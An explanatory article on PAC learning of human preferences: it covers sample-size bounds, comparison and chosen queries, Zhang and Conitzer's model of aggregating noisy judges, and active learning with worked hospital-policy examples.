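# Learning human preferences from comparisons and chosen questions: PAC guarantees and sample complexity

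## What does PAC learning promise, and what counts as a query?

Preference learning means working out, from people's answers to questions, a rule or a scoring of options that matches what those people want. Designers of recommendation systems, kidney exchanges and language models all face this task. Annotators expect to be paid, and volunteers leave unless they enjoy the exercise, so a designer on a fixed budget must decide how many answers to collect, from how many people, and whether to draw the questions at random or design them. Zhang and Conitzer (2019) raised these questions in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, which extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to groups of stakeholders whose judgments differ. PAC learning gives the number of examples after which a learned rule is probably nearly right.

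In *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that founded the field, Valiant (1984) pointed out that people recognise a table at once but find it hard to state the procedure they use. The same is often true of moral and practical judgments, so asking people for the rule itself, though simpler, often fails. The learner (the algorithm that gathers the answers) has to ask about particular cases and infer the rule from the replies.

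### The guarantee, and the bound for a finite class

Suppose a hospital wants a policy on releasing patient records to researchers. Ten yes/no features describe each request: the patients have consented, an ethics board has approved, the records contain no names, and so on. The ethics officer accepts a request when it has every feature on a list that the learner does not know.

The *concept class*, written C, is the set of rules that the learner assumes contains the true one. Here each rule is a list of required features (a conjunction), and ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists. The *data distribution* determines how often each kind of request appears, and the learner need not know it. A rule's *error* is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a new request from that distribution. The designer chooses ε, the largest error they will tolerate, and δ, the largest probability they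 will tolerate of getting a rule with error above ε. An algorithm is a PAC learner for C if, whichever rule in C is true and whatever the distribution, it outputs a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* why both allowances are necessary. Perfect accuracy is ruled out because some cases are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will miss them. Certainty is ruled out because any sample may happen to be very unrepresentative. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the old ones, so a policy learned from university requests has no guarantee on requests from drug companies.

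A short argument gives the number of examples. Let the learner collect m random cases with their true verdicts and output any rule in C that fits them all. This goes wrong only if some bad rule, one with error above ε, happens to fit. A given bad rule is right on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m independent cases with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |C| bad rules. By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances), the probability that any bad rule survives is at most |C|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

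m = (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the hospital, with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (6.93 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 199 labelled requests. Finding a rule that fits them is easy. The learner starts with all ten features on the list and removes any feature missing from a request the officer accepted. For other classes of rules, finding one that fits can be computationally hard, which is a separate problem from the number of answers needed.

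Of the three quantities in the formula, ε affects the count most. Halving it doubles the count from 199 to 398. Doubling the features to twenty, which squares the size of the class, raises the count only to 338, and cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises it only to 291. Better questions can therefore help most by reducing the count needed for high accuracy.

### Infinite classes, and classes without a correct rule

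Many policies weigh considerations against each other instead of requiring a fixed list. A *halfspace* is a rule that returns yes when a weighted sum of a case's features exceeds a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, so the class is infinite and ln|C| is no longer useful.

The replacement is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of k cases if its rules can produce all 2^k patterns of yes and no on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. With two features, a halfspace is one side of a straight line in a plane. Lines can split three points that are not on one line in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so the VC dimension of these halfspaces is 3. With d features it is d + 1. The hospital's class has VC dimension 10. It shatters the ten requests that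 each lack exactly one feature, because a rule can reject any subset of them and accept the rest by listing the features those rejected requests lack. It cannot shatter eleven cases, because that would take 2,048 rules and the class has fewer.

Servedio says that the VC dimension roughly takes the place of ln|C| in the bound. The number of random examples grows as (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The forum essay *VC Theory Overview* adds that a nearly matching lower bound exists, and that a class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. These are worst-case results over every rule in the class and every distribution. The same essay notes that for neural networks, the bound far exceeds the amount of data that suffices in practice.

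So far we have assumed that some rule in the class is exactly right, which is called the *realizable* case. That may well be false for the ethics officer, who may be inconsistent or may care about an eleventh feature nobody recorded. In the *agnostic* case, the learner drops this assumption and aims for an error within ε of the best rule in the class. It picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, which works if every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of independent draws is to stray far from its expected value. Together with the union bound, it shows that 2 ln(2|C|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. For the hospital, that is about 8,500 requests instead of 199, almost entirely because ε is now squared.

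### Kinds of query

A *query* is any question whose answer depends on the hidden rule. The simplest is the *label query*, which asks a person to judge a single case. A *comparison query* asks which of two options the person prefers, or which of two cases is more clearly acceptable.

PAC learning has let the learner ask questions from the start. Valiant gave the learner a routine that supplied random positive examples and an "oracle", which he suggested could be a human expert, that judged cases the learner chose. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, catalogued stronger questions. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an entire rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. Her example was learning which of two poker hands wins. A label query there presents a specific pair of hands, so it is also a comparison, while an equivalence query proposes a general rule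 for which hand wins. In *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011), the learner presents a set of cases and a label, and asks for one case that the label fits. For example, a hospital could show its officer fifty requests and ask for an unacceptable one, if there is one.

Besides their form, queries differ in how freely the learner can choose their content. In *passive learning*, cases are drawn at random from the data distribution. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses each question, usually based on earlier answers. It may select a case from a pool of unlabelled cases or make up a new one. Active learning is usually measured by *query complexity*, the number of questions people must answer, which does not include inspecting cases in the pool.

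Letting the learner compose its own cases gives it the most freedom but also causes the most practical problems. Angluin gave the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where the learner may have identified which features to test but be unable to produce a realistic image that has them. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) reports another criticism, that people may be unable to interpret composed questions.

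Random cases also provide information that chosen questions cannot. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) studied a learner that may ask any yes/no question but sees no random cases and does not know the distribution. They proved that it can learn a class under every distribution only if the class is finite. If the class is infinite, any finite series of answers can leave infinitely many candidates open, and the learner cannot tell which of their disagreements involve common cases and which involve rare ones. A pool of unlabelled cases largely solves this problem, because it shows where requests tend to fall.

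### The fewest answers that could suffice

Each yes/no answer divides the remaining rules into two groups, and in the worst case the true rule is in the larger one. At least |C|/2^q rules may therefore remain after q answers, however well the learner chooses its questions. To identify the true rule, the learner needs at least log₂|C| answers, which is ten in the hospital example.

Allowing some error can lower this minimum, and Kulkarni and colleagues worked out by how much. For a known distribution, |C| is replaced by the smallest number of rules needed so that every rule in the class is within 2ε of one of them. Allowing a failure probability δ reduces the minimum by a further log₂(1/(1 − δ)) questions, or 0.07 when δ is 0.05. The minimum drops a long way under distributions where many rules nearly coincide, but under others it does not drop at all. Suppose each of the ten requests that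 lack a single feature makes up slightly more than 5% of the total, and the rest are complete requests, which every rule accepts. One wrong verdict among the ten then exceeds the limit of ε = 0.05, so the learner has to know all ten verdicts. Since there are 1,024 possible patterns, it needs ten answers.

Ten questions are also enough here. The learner shows the officer the ten requests one by one. If she accepts the request that lacks only consent, for example, then consent is not on her list. With random draws, the striking-off method works only once all ten requests have turned up, which takes roughly a hundred draws for 95% confidence. The guarantee of 199 draws covers every distribution, so it overstates the number needed under this one. Measured against that guarantee, better yes/no questions could at most reduce the number from 199 to 10.

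The 6.93 in the bound is ln 1,024, which is ten bits expressed in natural logarithms. The saving comes from the rest of the 199, which is due to the 3.00 for confidence and the multiplication by 1/ε = 20, needed because informative cases appear only by chance. Kulkarni and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general: for a fixed distribution, free choice of yes/no questions gains a factor of 1/ε, some constants and a term inside the logarithm. That gain can be large. For halfspaces, a tenfold cut in ε multiplies the random-example bound by about ten, but adds only three or four questions per feature to the lower bound for chosen questions.

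Whether a learner can reach the floor depends on the form of its questions. Angluin showed this with rules that accept exactly one case. Ten yes/no features describe 1,024 possible requests, so there are again 1,024 such rules and the floor is again ten questions. If the learner may use only label queries, each "no" eliminates a single rule, and exact identification can take 1,023 questions. Asking instead whether the one acceptable request has a particular feature, such as consent, would halve the number of remaining rules each time. The 199 random labelled cases still suffice for an approximately correct rule, since that bound depends on the class only through its size. If each question has k possible replies, where k is more than two, the floor falls to log₂|C| divided by log₂k.

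### Utilities, comparisons and two different goals

When people compare options, the learner is usually trying to learn a score for each option instead of a yes/no rule. A *linear utility* is a weighted sum of an option's features, u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the learner tries to find the weights. A person who answers without mistakes prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y), the weighted sum of the feature differences x − y, is positive. Each comparison therefore labels a difference x − y, and the labeling rule is a halfspace with its threshold at zero. Ge and colleagues use this equivalence to apply results about halfspaces to preferences.

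Real answers waver, most of all between options of similar value. The *Bradley–Terry model* represents this by making the chance of a choice depend on the gap in utility:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. With a linear utility, fitting this model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, according to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Larger weights then describe someone who chooses more consistently. If a person never errs, doubling every weight changes no answer, so the learner can recover at most the weights' proportions.

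A learner can aim to predict answers or to recover the weights. For prediction, the error is the probability that the learned utility and the true one order a random pair differently. Ge and colleagues measure this error against the person's true preference rather than their actual reply, which is noisy. When two options differ in utility by 1, even a learner that knew the weights exactly would mispredict 27% of replies. For recovery, the error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

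A learner can predict a person's answers without recovering the weights behind them. Suppose a letting agent describes flats by cheapness and size, both of which tenants welcome, and every pair on offer contains one flat that is both cheaper and larger. Every tenant picks that flat, so the learner predicts each answer perfectly. But it learns nothing about how much size a tenant would give up for a lower rent, because someone who cares only about rent and someone who cares only about size give the same answers. Ge and colleagues use pairs of this kind to prove that, under some distributions, no finite number of error-free random comparisons recovers the weights. An agent who will only ever show such pairs doesn't need the weights, but they are needed to choose between a small cheap flat and a large expensive one on a tenant's behalf.

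## How many people and judgments does learning from labelled cases need?

The hospital in the previous section had one ethics officer, and the right policy was hers. When the members of a panel disagree, the learner needs an assumption about what their answers are evidence for. Zhang and Conitzer assume that there is one correct rule and that each person holds a distorted version of it. Under this assumption, the number of people to ask is separate from the number of answers to collect.

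### One correct rule, many noisy copies

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, some rule c* in a finite concept class C is correct. Each of N people has a personal rule, drawn independently from a distribution that depends on c*. Each person labels q random cases, always following their personal rule. The learner sees all Nq labels, knows who gave each one, and must output c* with probability at least 1 − δ. Zhang and Conitzer require exact recovery because, in a finite class, a small enough error tolerance ε leaves c* as the only acceptable output.

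The noise comes from differences between people, each of whom answers consistently. Someone who wrongly thinks that board approval is unnecessary makes the same mistake on every request that lacks it, so repeating the question doesn't help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, the same person may answer differently the second time. Without noise, everyone holds c*, so one person is enough and the problem is ordinary PAC learning.

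Zhang and Conitzer illustrate the problem with three people who each judge three cases. The paper doesn't name the cases' features, so the table uses three feature names from the hospital example.

| Person | Consent | Board approval | No names | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | no | accept |
| Alice | yes | no | yes | accept |
| Alice | yes | yes | no | accept |
| Bob | yes | no | no | reject |
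| Bob | yes | no | yes | accept |
| Bob | no | no | yes | reject |
| Charlie | yes | no | no | reject |
| Charlie | yes | yes | no | accept |
| Charlie | no | no | yes | reject |

Each person's answers fit some list of required features. Alice's fit consent alone, Bob's fit consent and no names, and Charlie's fit either approval alone or consent and approval. One way to combine the nine answers is to choose the list that contradicts the fewest of them. That list is consent alone, which contradicts only Bob's and Charlie's rejections of the request that has consent and nothing else.

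Another way is to take the majority verdict on each of the four distinct requests, then choose the list that contradicts the fewest of those verdicts. Four lists tie with one contradiction each: consent; approval; consent and approval; consent and no names. If the tie-break picks approval alone, the hospital will release records without the patients' consent.

The learner could also work out each person's list, apply all three lists to every possible request, and take the majority verdict. Whichever list Charlie holds, this method accepts the requests that have consent and at least one of the other two features, a policy that no list of required features can express. If the three people instead vote on which features to require, only consent wins a majority. Philosophers call the first method conclusion-based voting and the second premise-based voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia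 of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the better choice depends roughly on whether people are more reliable about the conclusion or about the premises.

### Minimising total error

Zhang and Conitzer prove a guarantee for the method that outputs the rule contradicting the fewest answers. The guarantee depends on two properties of the noise.

The gap, α, measures how strongly people's rules favour the correct rule, c*, on average. Averaged over people, the fraction of cases on which a person's rule disagrees with c* must be at least α smaller than the fraction on which it disagrees with any rival rule. This must hold whichever rule is correct.

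The spread, β, measures how much people differ from one another. A random person's disagreement with any fixed rule must be *sub-Gaussian* with parameter β, which roughly means that large deviations from its average are no more likely than under a bell curve with standard deviation β.

The method then recovers c* from

N = O(β² log(|C|/δ) / α²) people and Nq = O(log(|C|/δ) / α²) answers in total,

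where O(·) leaves out constant factors.

Both counts matter because sampling can introduce two errors. The sampled cases may misrepresent how often these N people disagree with a rule, and more answers from any of them reduce that risk. The N people may also misrepresent the population, and only adding more people reduces that risk. If both errors stay below α/6 for every rule, the correct rule still has the fewest contradictions.

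Since a disagreement is a fraction between 0 and 1, β never needs to exceed 1/2. Setting β to 1/2 makes the two formulas the same up to a constant, so one answer per person is enough. Every answer then comes from a new person and a new case, so the answers are independent. This is the agnostic problem of the previous section, with c* as the best rule in the class, and the earlier formula applies with α in place of ε. For the ten-feature hospital and a gap of 0.05, about 8,500 people would answer one question each.

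A more uniform group can be smaller. If nobody's rule differs from the correct one in more than 5% of cases, β is at most 0.05. With the constants in Zhang and Conitzer's proof, the minimum number of people is then 4β², or at most 1%, of the number of answers. If recruitment is expensive, a designer could recruit a hundredth as many people and ask each of them a hundred questions. With fewer people than the minimum, the guarantee fails however many questions each person answers.

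The gap condition is a stronger assumption about the population. In Zhang and Conitzer's extreme case, the noise turns each rule into one particular other rule, so everyone holds the same wrong rule. The method then recovers that wrong rule, and more data makes this more certain.

### Learning each person's rule, then voting

The second general method uses information about who gave each answer. The learner infers each person's rule from that person's answers alone, as in ordinary PAC learning. It then labels every possible case by a majority vote of the inferred rules.

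This method needs a finite number of possible cases, |X|. Any two rules in the class must disagree on at least a fraction α₀ of cases, so that a person's answers can identify their rule. On every single case, a random person must be right with probability at least 1/2 + θ. Zhang and Conitzer show that the vote then returns c* given

N = O(log(|X|/δ) / θ²) people and q = O(log(|C| log|X| / (θδ)) / α₀) answers from each.

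The number of people depends on |X| because the vote must be correct on every case at once. For the same reason, the condition on θ fails if most people misjudge even one case, however rare. The gap condition instead averages over all the cases on which two rules differ.

Either method can have the better guarantee. In one distribution from the previous section, each of the ten requests lacking one feature makes up just over 5% of the total, and the rest are complete. Suppose a random person judges each of those ten correctly with probability 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, voting works with about 305 people who give 327 answers each, or roughly 100,000 answers in all. For error minimisation, the closest rival rules differ from c* on 5% of requests, where people favour c* by 60 to 40, so the gap is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With one answer per person, error minimisation then needs about 212,000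 people.

Voting needs more than one or two answers from each person, because a rule inferred from so few is mostly guesswork. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect in a method that combines judges' comparisons of language models. More judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons, but when there were few, spreading them over more judges could make it worse because the summary of each judge became noisier. Collecting one answer per person is therefore safe only with a method that doesn't estimate individuals.

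### The exam model

The general theorems assume little about the rules or the noise. Zhang and Conitzer show that a tailored algorithm can do much better in a specific setting, which they describe as marking exams.

An exam has d true/false questions. In the simplest version, all questions carry equal marks, and a paper passes if it has more right answers than wrong ones. The hidden rule is the correct answer key. Each judge has a personal key, in which each answer is independently copied from the correct key with probability 1 − η and otherwise chosen by a fair coin toss, so it is wrong with probability η/2. When the noise rate η is 0, every judge has the correct key, and when it is 1, the keys are random. Judges mark random papers by their own keys and report only pass or fail. In the hospital example, the corresponding policy counts each feature for or against release, all with equal weight,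 and the learner must find out which way each one counts.

The algorithm determines the correct answer to one question at a time. For question 1, it counts the verdicts in which "true" goes with a pass or "false" goes with a fail. If these make up more than half of the verdicts, it records "true" as the correct answer, and otherwise "false". It then reuses the same verdicts for each of the other questions.

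This works because each question has a small but detectable influence on the verdict. Question 1 decides a judge's verdict only when exactly half of the other answers on the paper match that judge's key. With d questions, this happens on about 0.8/√d of random papers, or 8% when d is 101. So if a judge's key has "true" for question 1, the paper's answer to it matches the verdict 54% of the time instead of 50%. Averaged over judges with a noise rate of 0.5, this falls to 52%. The number of answers needed to detect a bias is proportional to the inverse square of its size, which here is d/(1 − η)². Getting all d questions right at once multiplies this number by log(d/δ).

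In this example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 9,600 verdicts are enough for 95% confidence in the entire key, and each verdict can come from a different person. The table compares the general guarantees, omitting constants and, in the first two rows, logarithms.

| Method | People | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total error | at most one per answer | d²/(1 − η)² |
| Learn each rule, then vote | d²/(1 − η)² | d^(7/2)/(1 − η)² |
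| Tailored algorithm | log(d/δ)/(1 − η)² | d log(d/δ)/(1 − η)² |

Comparing only the powers of d, at d = 100 the error-minimisation guarantee requires 100 times as many answers as the tailored algorithm, and the voting guarantee requires 100,000 times as many. The guarantees are upper bounds, so the general methods may need fewer answers in practice than the table shows.

Zhang and Conitzer's d² figure looks too low, because their calculation of the gap leaves out a judge's mistakes on the other questions. Two keys that differ only on question 1 give different verdicts only on papers where the other answers split evenly according to the correct key. A judge who makes mistakes on other questions rarely sees an even split on those papers, so question 1 rarely decides that judge's verdict. Including these mistakes shrinks the gap at a fixed noise rate from about (1 − η)/√d to about (1 − η)/d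 and raises the guarantee to about d³ answers, which makes the tailored algorithm's advantage even larger.

That advantage depends on the features being independent. Zhang and Conitzer allow any symmetric distribution without extreme tails, provided every feature has the same one. Real features tend to occur together. A feature that counts against release but usually accompanies several that count in favour would match the verdict more often than not, so the algorithm would wrongly treat it as counting in favour.

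A second algorithm handles features of different importance. It assumes that the weights are whole numbers up to a fixed limit and that the features follow independent bell curves of different widths. The learner measures how strongly each feature correlates with the verdict, corrects for the feature's width, and rounds the ratios between features to the nearest permitted fractions. This recovers the weights up to a common multiple. The number of answers needed depends on d, δ and η as before, but the count in the proof also includes a factor of 100,000 and a high power of the largest weight. Judges in this version may be wrong about whether a feature counts for or against, but never about how much it matters. In many real disagreements, however, people all value privacy and research but weigh them differently.

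### Why the number of people cannot fall further

Suppose each judge hands over their entire key. The learner's best estimate for each question is the majority answer, and the chance that the majority is wrong falls roughly as e^(−N(1−η)²/2). The learner must get all d questions right, so this chance must be at most about δ/d for each. Zhang and Conitzer conclude that any algorithm needs at least on the order of log(d/δ)/(1 − η)² people, which matches their upper bound up to a constant. With 101 questions, a noise rate of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the minimum is 39 judges.

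This lower bound holds even though the learner knows every judge's rule exactly. Asking the same judges more questions, in any format, cannot reveal more about the correct key than their own keys do. Better questions can reduce the number of answers needed from each person, but in this model they cannot lower the minimum number of people.

The lower bound on answers applies only to random cases with one answer per person, when 1 − η is at least on the order of 1/√d. The correct key contains d bits. On a typical paper, the judges' mistakes almost hide the margin between pass and fail, so the correct key shifts the chance of a pass away from 50% by only about 1 − η. Each answer therefore conveys about (1 − η)² bits, and the learner needs at least on the order of d/(1 − η)² answers. The tailored algorithm exceeds this by a factor of log(d/δ), which Zhang and Conitzer suspect comes from their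 proof technique.

If people give several answers each, the lower bound of log₂|C| from the previous section still applies, and here it equals d. At a moderate noise rate, choosing better yes/no questions could therefore save little more than a logarithmic factor in this model.

The factor of 1/(1 − η)² arises because no judge is right about everything. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) studied a crowd in which a clear majority, say 70%, label every case correctly and the rest may answer in any way. One answer per person is again enough, and the total number of answers is a constant multiple of the number of labels that ordinary PAC learning needs. Their algorithm runs efficiently whenever the ordinary problem has an efficient algorithm. Their result doesn't apply to the 101-question exam with a noise rate of 0.5, because the chance that a given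 judge has a perfect key is less than one in a trillion.

Data from real raters also support counting people separately from answers. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the safety of 350 conversations with a language model. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many raters a reliable statistical test would need. On one error measure, the best number of raters for DICES was 40 when the analysis ignored how each rater behaved across conversations, and 100 when it included this. The paper is about evaluating models rather than learning a rule, but the cause of the increase is the same as in Zhang and Conitzer's model, where one person's answers share that person's leanings.

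### What if there is no correct rule?

Zhang and Conitzer take no position on whether moral questions have one correct answer, which many people doubt. They say that people can use their method without believing in a correct rule, and that the rule may be only a "useful fiction", as it sometimes is in voting theory.

The Marquis de Condorcet set the precedent in the eighteenth century by treating votes as noisy estimates of a true ranking. In his model, each voter orders any two options correctly with the same probability, which is above one half. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) worked out how many such votes are needed to recover the entire ranking. For a large family of voting rules, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule does better. The plurality rule, which counts only first choices, needs exponentially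 many. As in the exam model, adding a few people improves accuracy considerably if their errors are independent and they are right more often than wrong.

Both conditions are doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence each other still share evidence, concepts and training, and that these common causes make their errors coincide. Recruiting at random from a large population makes errors independent once we condition on the influences it shares. But the population must still lean towards the correct rule under those influences, which will sometimes be misleading. If there is a one in ten chance that standard guidance has misled most ethics officers about some feature, the probability of learning the wrong policy stays near 10% or above however many officers the hospital asks, so a guarantee with a δ of 0.001 would not hold.

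Real raters disagree a lot, and partly in systematic ways. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement coefficient of 0.24 for the DICES safety ratings, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is about chance level. Raters' demographics predicted those ratings only weakly, but were good predictors of toxicity judgments in another dataset. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual behaviour predict safety labels better than demographics do.

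*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted a separate model to each DICES rater, much like the first stage of the voting method. It found systematic differences in safety priorities between demographic groups, including views that a majority vote would suppress. Experts also disagree, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health, attributes their disagreements to different normative frameworks.

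Error minimisation cannot distinguish a principled minority from noise. Suppose 60% of a population hold rule A and 40% hold rule B. Rule A has a lower average disagreement with the population than B or any compromise between them, so error minimisation returns A given enough answers. The model then treats the other 40% as people who hold A but make mistakes applying it.

That outcome has a meaning even if nobody is mistaken. If each person gives one answer, the agnostic guarantee still applies, so the learned rule's average disagreement with the population is probably within ε of the lowest possible. Treating the minority as mistaken is therefore harmless when calculating sample sizes, but it gives no reason why the minority should accept A.

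Conitzer had taken both sides of this question in earlier work. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues argued that combining many people's views might produce a morally better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". They also wrote that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer and that it may be enough to know how much different groups value different considerations.

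A PAC guarantee also doesn't have to assume that a correct rule exists. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) place opinions on a line and assume that each voter approves of everything within some interval. The learner looks for the interval with the greatest net approval, giving more weight to issues that come up more often. If the allowed error ε is measured as a fraction of the voters, the number of random issues needed grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, much as in agnostic learning. The model assumes that every voter judges every sampled issue.

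Blair and colleagues simulated 100 voters to see how they could ask fewer questions. Asking only some of the voters about each issue quickly made the result worse. The voters' intervals were independent, so the answers of some voters gave little information about the others. Blair and colleagues expect a smaller loss where opinions are correlated. Asking every voter a few well-chosen questions worked much better. Finding the two ends of each voter's interval took slightly more than 30 questions per voter in a pool of 100,000 issues.

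### Extensions that Zhang and Conitzer leave open

Zhang and Conitzer suggest letting the learner choose the cases, and note that their voting method still applies. The learner could also choose whom to ask about each case. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) assigns each selected case to one labeller, based on how accurate the labellers are and how many cases each can handle. Zhang and Conitzer assume that everyone's rule comes from the same distribution, so the learner has no reason in advance to prefer one person to another. Choosing among people becomes useful once some are known to be more reliable or to represent different groups.

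They also propose showing a case to three people and asking for a joint verdict. They do not analyse comparisons, although both projects that motivate their paper used them. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, and participants in a kidney exchange study chose between patients.

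## What is saved by choosing which cases people label?

Zhang and Conitzer's sample bounds assume that people label cases drawn at random. A learner that picks the cases itself needs only a tiny fraction of those labels for some rules, but for others, including most halfspaces, picking the cases can save almost nothing.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose the ethics officer looks at a single number, the risk that someone could re-identify a patient, and accepts every request whose risk is below some limit. The learner has to find the limit.

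If the requests are random, the learner can estimate her limit as the highest risk she has accepted. The error exceeds ε only if no sampled request falls in the band just below her limit that holds a fraction ε of all requests. A sample of m requests misses this band with probability (1 − ε)^m, which for ε = 0.01 falls to 5% at m = 299. Most of those labels add no information, because once she has accepted a request with a 3% risk, the learner already knows she would accept one with a 2% risk.

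A learner that chooses its questions can collect the same 299 requests unlabelled, sort them by risk and ask about the middle one. If she accepts it, she would also accept every less risky request, and if she rejects it, she would also reject every riskier one. Her limit could be in any of 300 positions, and each answer halves the number left, so nine answers settle all 299 labels. If the pool is so large that the distribution of risks is effectively known, seven answers are enough, because they narrow the limit to a band containing 1/128 of requests. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the number of chosen questions from seven to ten, but it raises the number of randomly chosen requests she must label from 299 to about 3,000. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls the change from 1/ε to log(1/ε) an exponential speedup.

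### Why the saving disappears for halfspaces

Now suppose the officer accepts a request if its scientific value minus some multiple of its privacy risk exceeds a threshold. This rule is a halfspace. Suppose also that more valuable studies always need more revealing records, with diminishing returns, so that on a graph of value against risk the requests lie on a curve that flattens as it rises. A straight line can cut off any short stretch of such a curve, so for every such stretch there is a possible officer who accepts only the requests in it. She has a high threshold, and the weight she gives to risk determines which stretch she accepts.

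If the curve is divided into 99 stretches, each with slightly more than 1% of requests, and she accepts only the requests in one stretch, a learner with ε = 0.01 has to find that stretch. A "no" to a request rules out only the stretch it came from. If all 99 are equally likely, the learner must try 94 to have a 95% chance of naming the right one. Random sampling would take about 300 labels, roughly three times as many. The ratio is the same at ε = 0.001, where choosing takes about 950 labels and random sampling about 3,000.

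Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) proved the lower bound using cases on a circle and rules that accept everything except one small arc. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels however it picks them, even if it can inspect unlimited unlabelled cases. The difficulty is the same as with Angluin's rules that accept exactly one case.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) describes a general test that Hanneke and Yang published in 2015. Suppose that, for each case in a set, the class contains a rule that differs from a given rule in the class on that case and on no other case in the set. The *star number* is the size of the largest such set. For thresholds on a line it is 2, because moving the threshold can change the verdict on a single case only if that case is the nearest one on either side. For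 halfspaces with two or more features it is infinite. Under the worst distribution, an infinite class with a finite star number needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, and one with an infinite star number needs at least on the order of 1/ε.

Halfspaces can require many labels under natural distributions too. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, consider cases spread evenly through a ball. With d features, any learner restricted to labels needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) of them, ignoring a factor that depends on d. The exponent is 1/3 with two features and 9/11 with ten. It comes from the number of non-overlapping caps of probability ε that fit around the ball, since a halfspace can cut off any one of them.

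### Rare verdicts

Some rules in the same class can be learned from few labels. Dasgupta's method for the circle labels random cases until it has seen both verdicts, then uses binary search to find the two boundaries between them. If an officer accepts 30% of the requests on the curve, the method sees both verdicts after about four random labels on average, and the two searches bring the total to about twenty. If she accepts only 2%, it needs about fifty labels just to find the first acceptable request.

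This dependence on the officer explains a result that seems to contradict the lower bound. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a 2010 proof that active learning always beats passive learning asymptotically. For any one officer, finding the first acceptable request takes a fixed number of labels on average, and further accuracy then takes only on the order of log(1/ε) more. The two results are compatible because the lower bound considers a stricter officer each time ε shrinks. The asymptotic result is of little help to a designer, because after a long run of rejections the learner can't tell an officer who accepts nothing from one who accepts a stretch it hasn't tried. The learner may therefore already have a good rule but no grounds to stop.

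### Asking only where the remaining rules disagree

Binary search works only when the cases can be put in order. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a more general method in 1994, now known as CAL after their initials. It assumes that some rule in the class is exactly right, and proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the *version space*, the set of rules consistent with every answer so far.
2. Draw an unlabelled case. If all the rules in the version space give it the same verdict, record that verdict without asking.
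3. If they disagree, ask the person and discard every rule that the answer contradicts.
4. Repeat until there are as many labelled cases as passive learning needs, then output any remaining rule.

The true rule never leaves the version space, so every verdict the learner records without asking is correct. The learner ends up with the same labelled sample and the same guarantee as a passive learner, but asks fewer questions.

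In the threshold example, under CAL, a person labels a request only if its risk lies between the highest accepted so far and the lowest rejected. The kth request lies there only if it is the closest to the limit on its side among the first k, and the probability of that is at most 2/k. Over 299 requests, this adds up to about 12 labels on average. Binary search needs only nine because it can pick the middle request, whereas CAL takes requests in the order they arrive.

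The saving depends on how quickly the area of disagreement shrinks. The distance between two rules is the fraction of cases on which their verdicts differ. For a given r, the area of disagreement is the set of cases on which at least two rules within distance r of the true one differ. The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, is the probability that a random case falls in this area, divided by r, at its largest over all r above ε. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, describes θ as a measure of how much of the space remains ambiguous among rules with error at most r.

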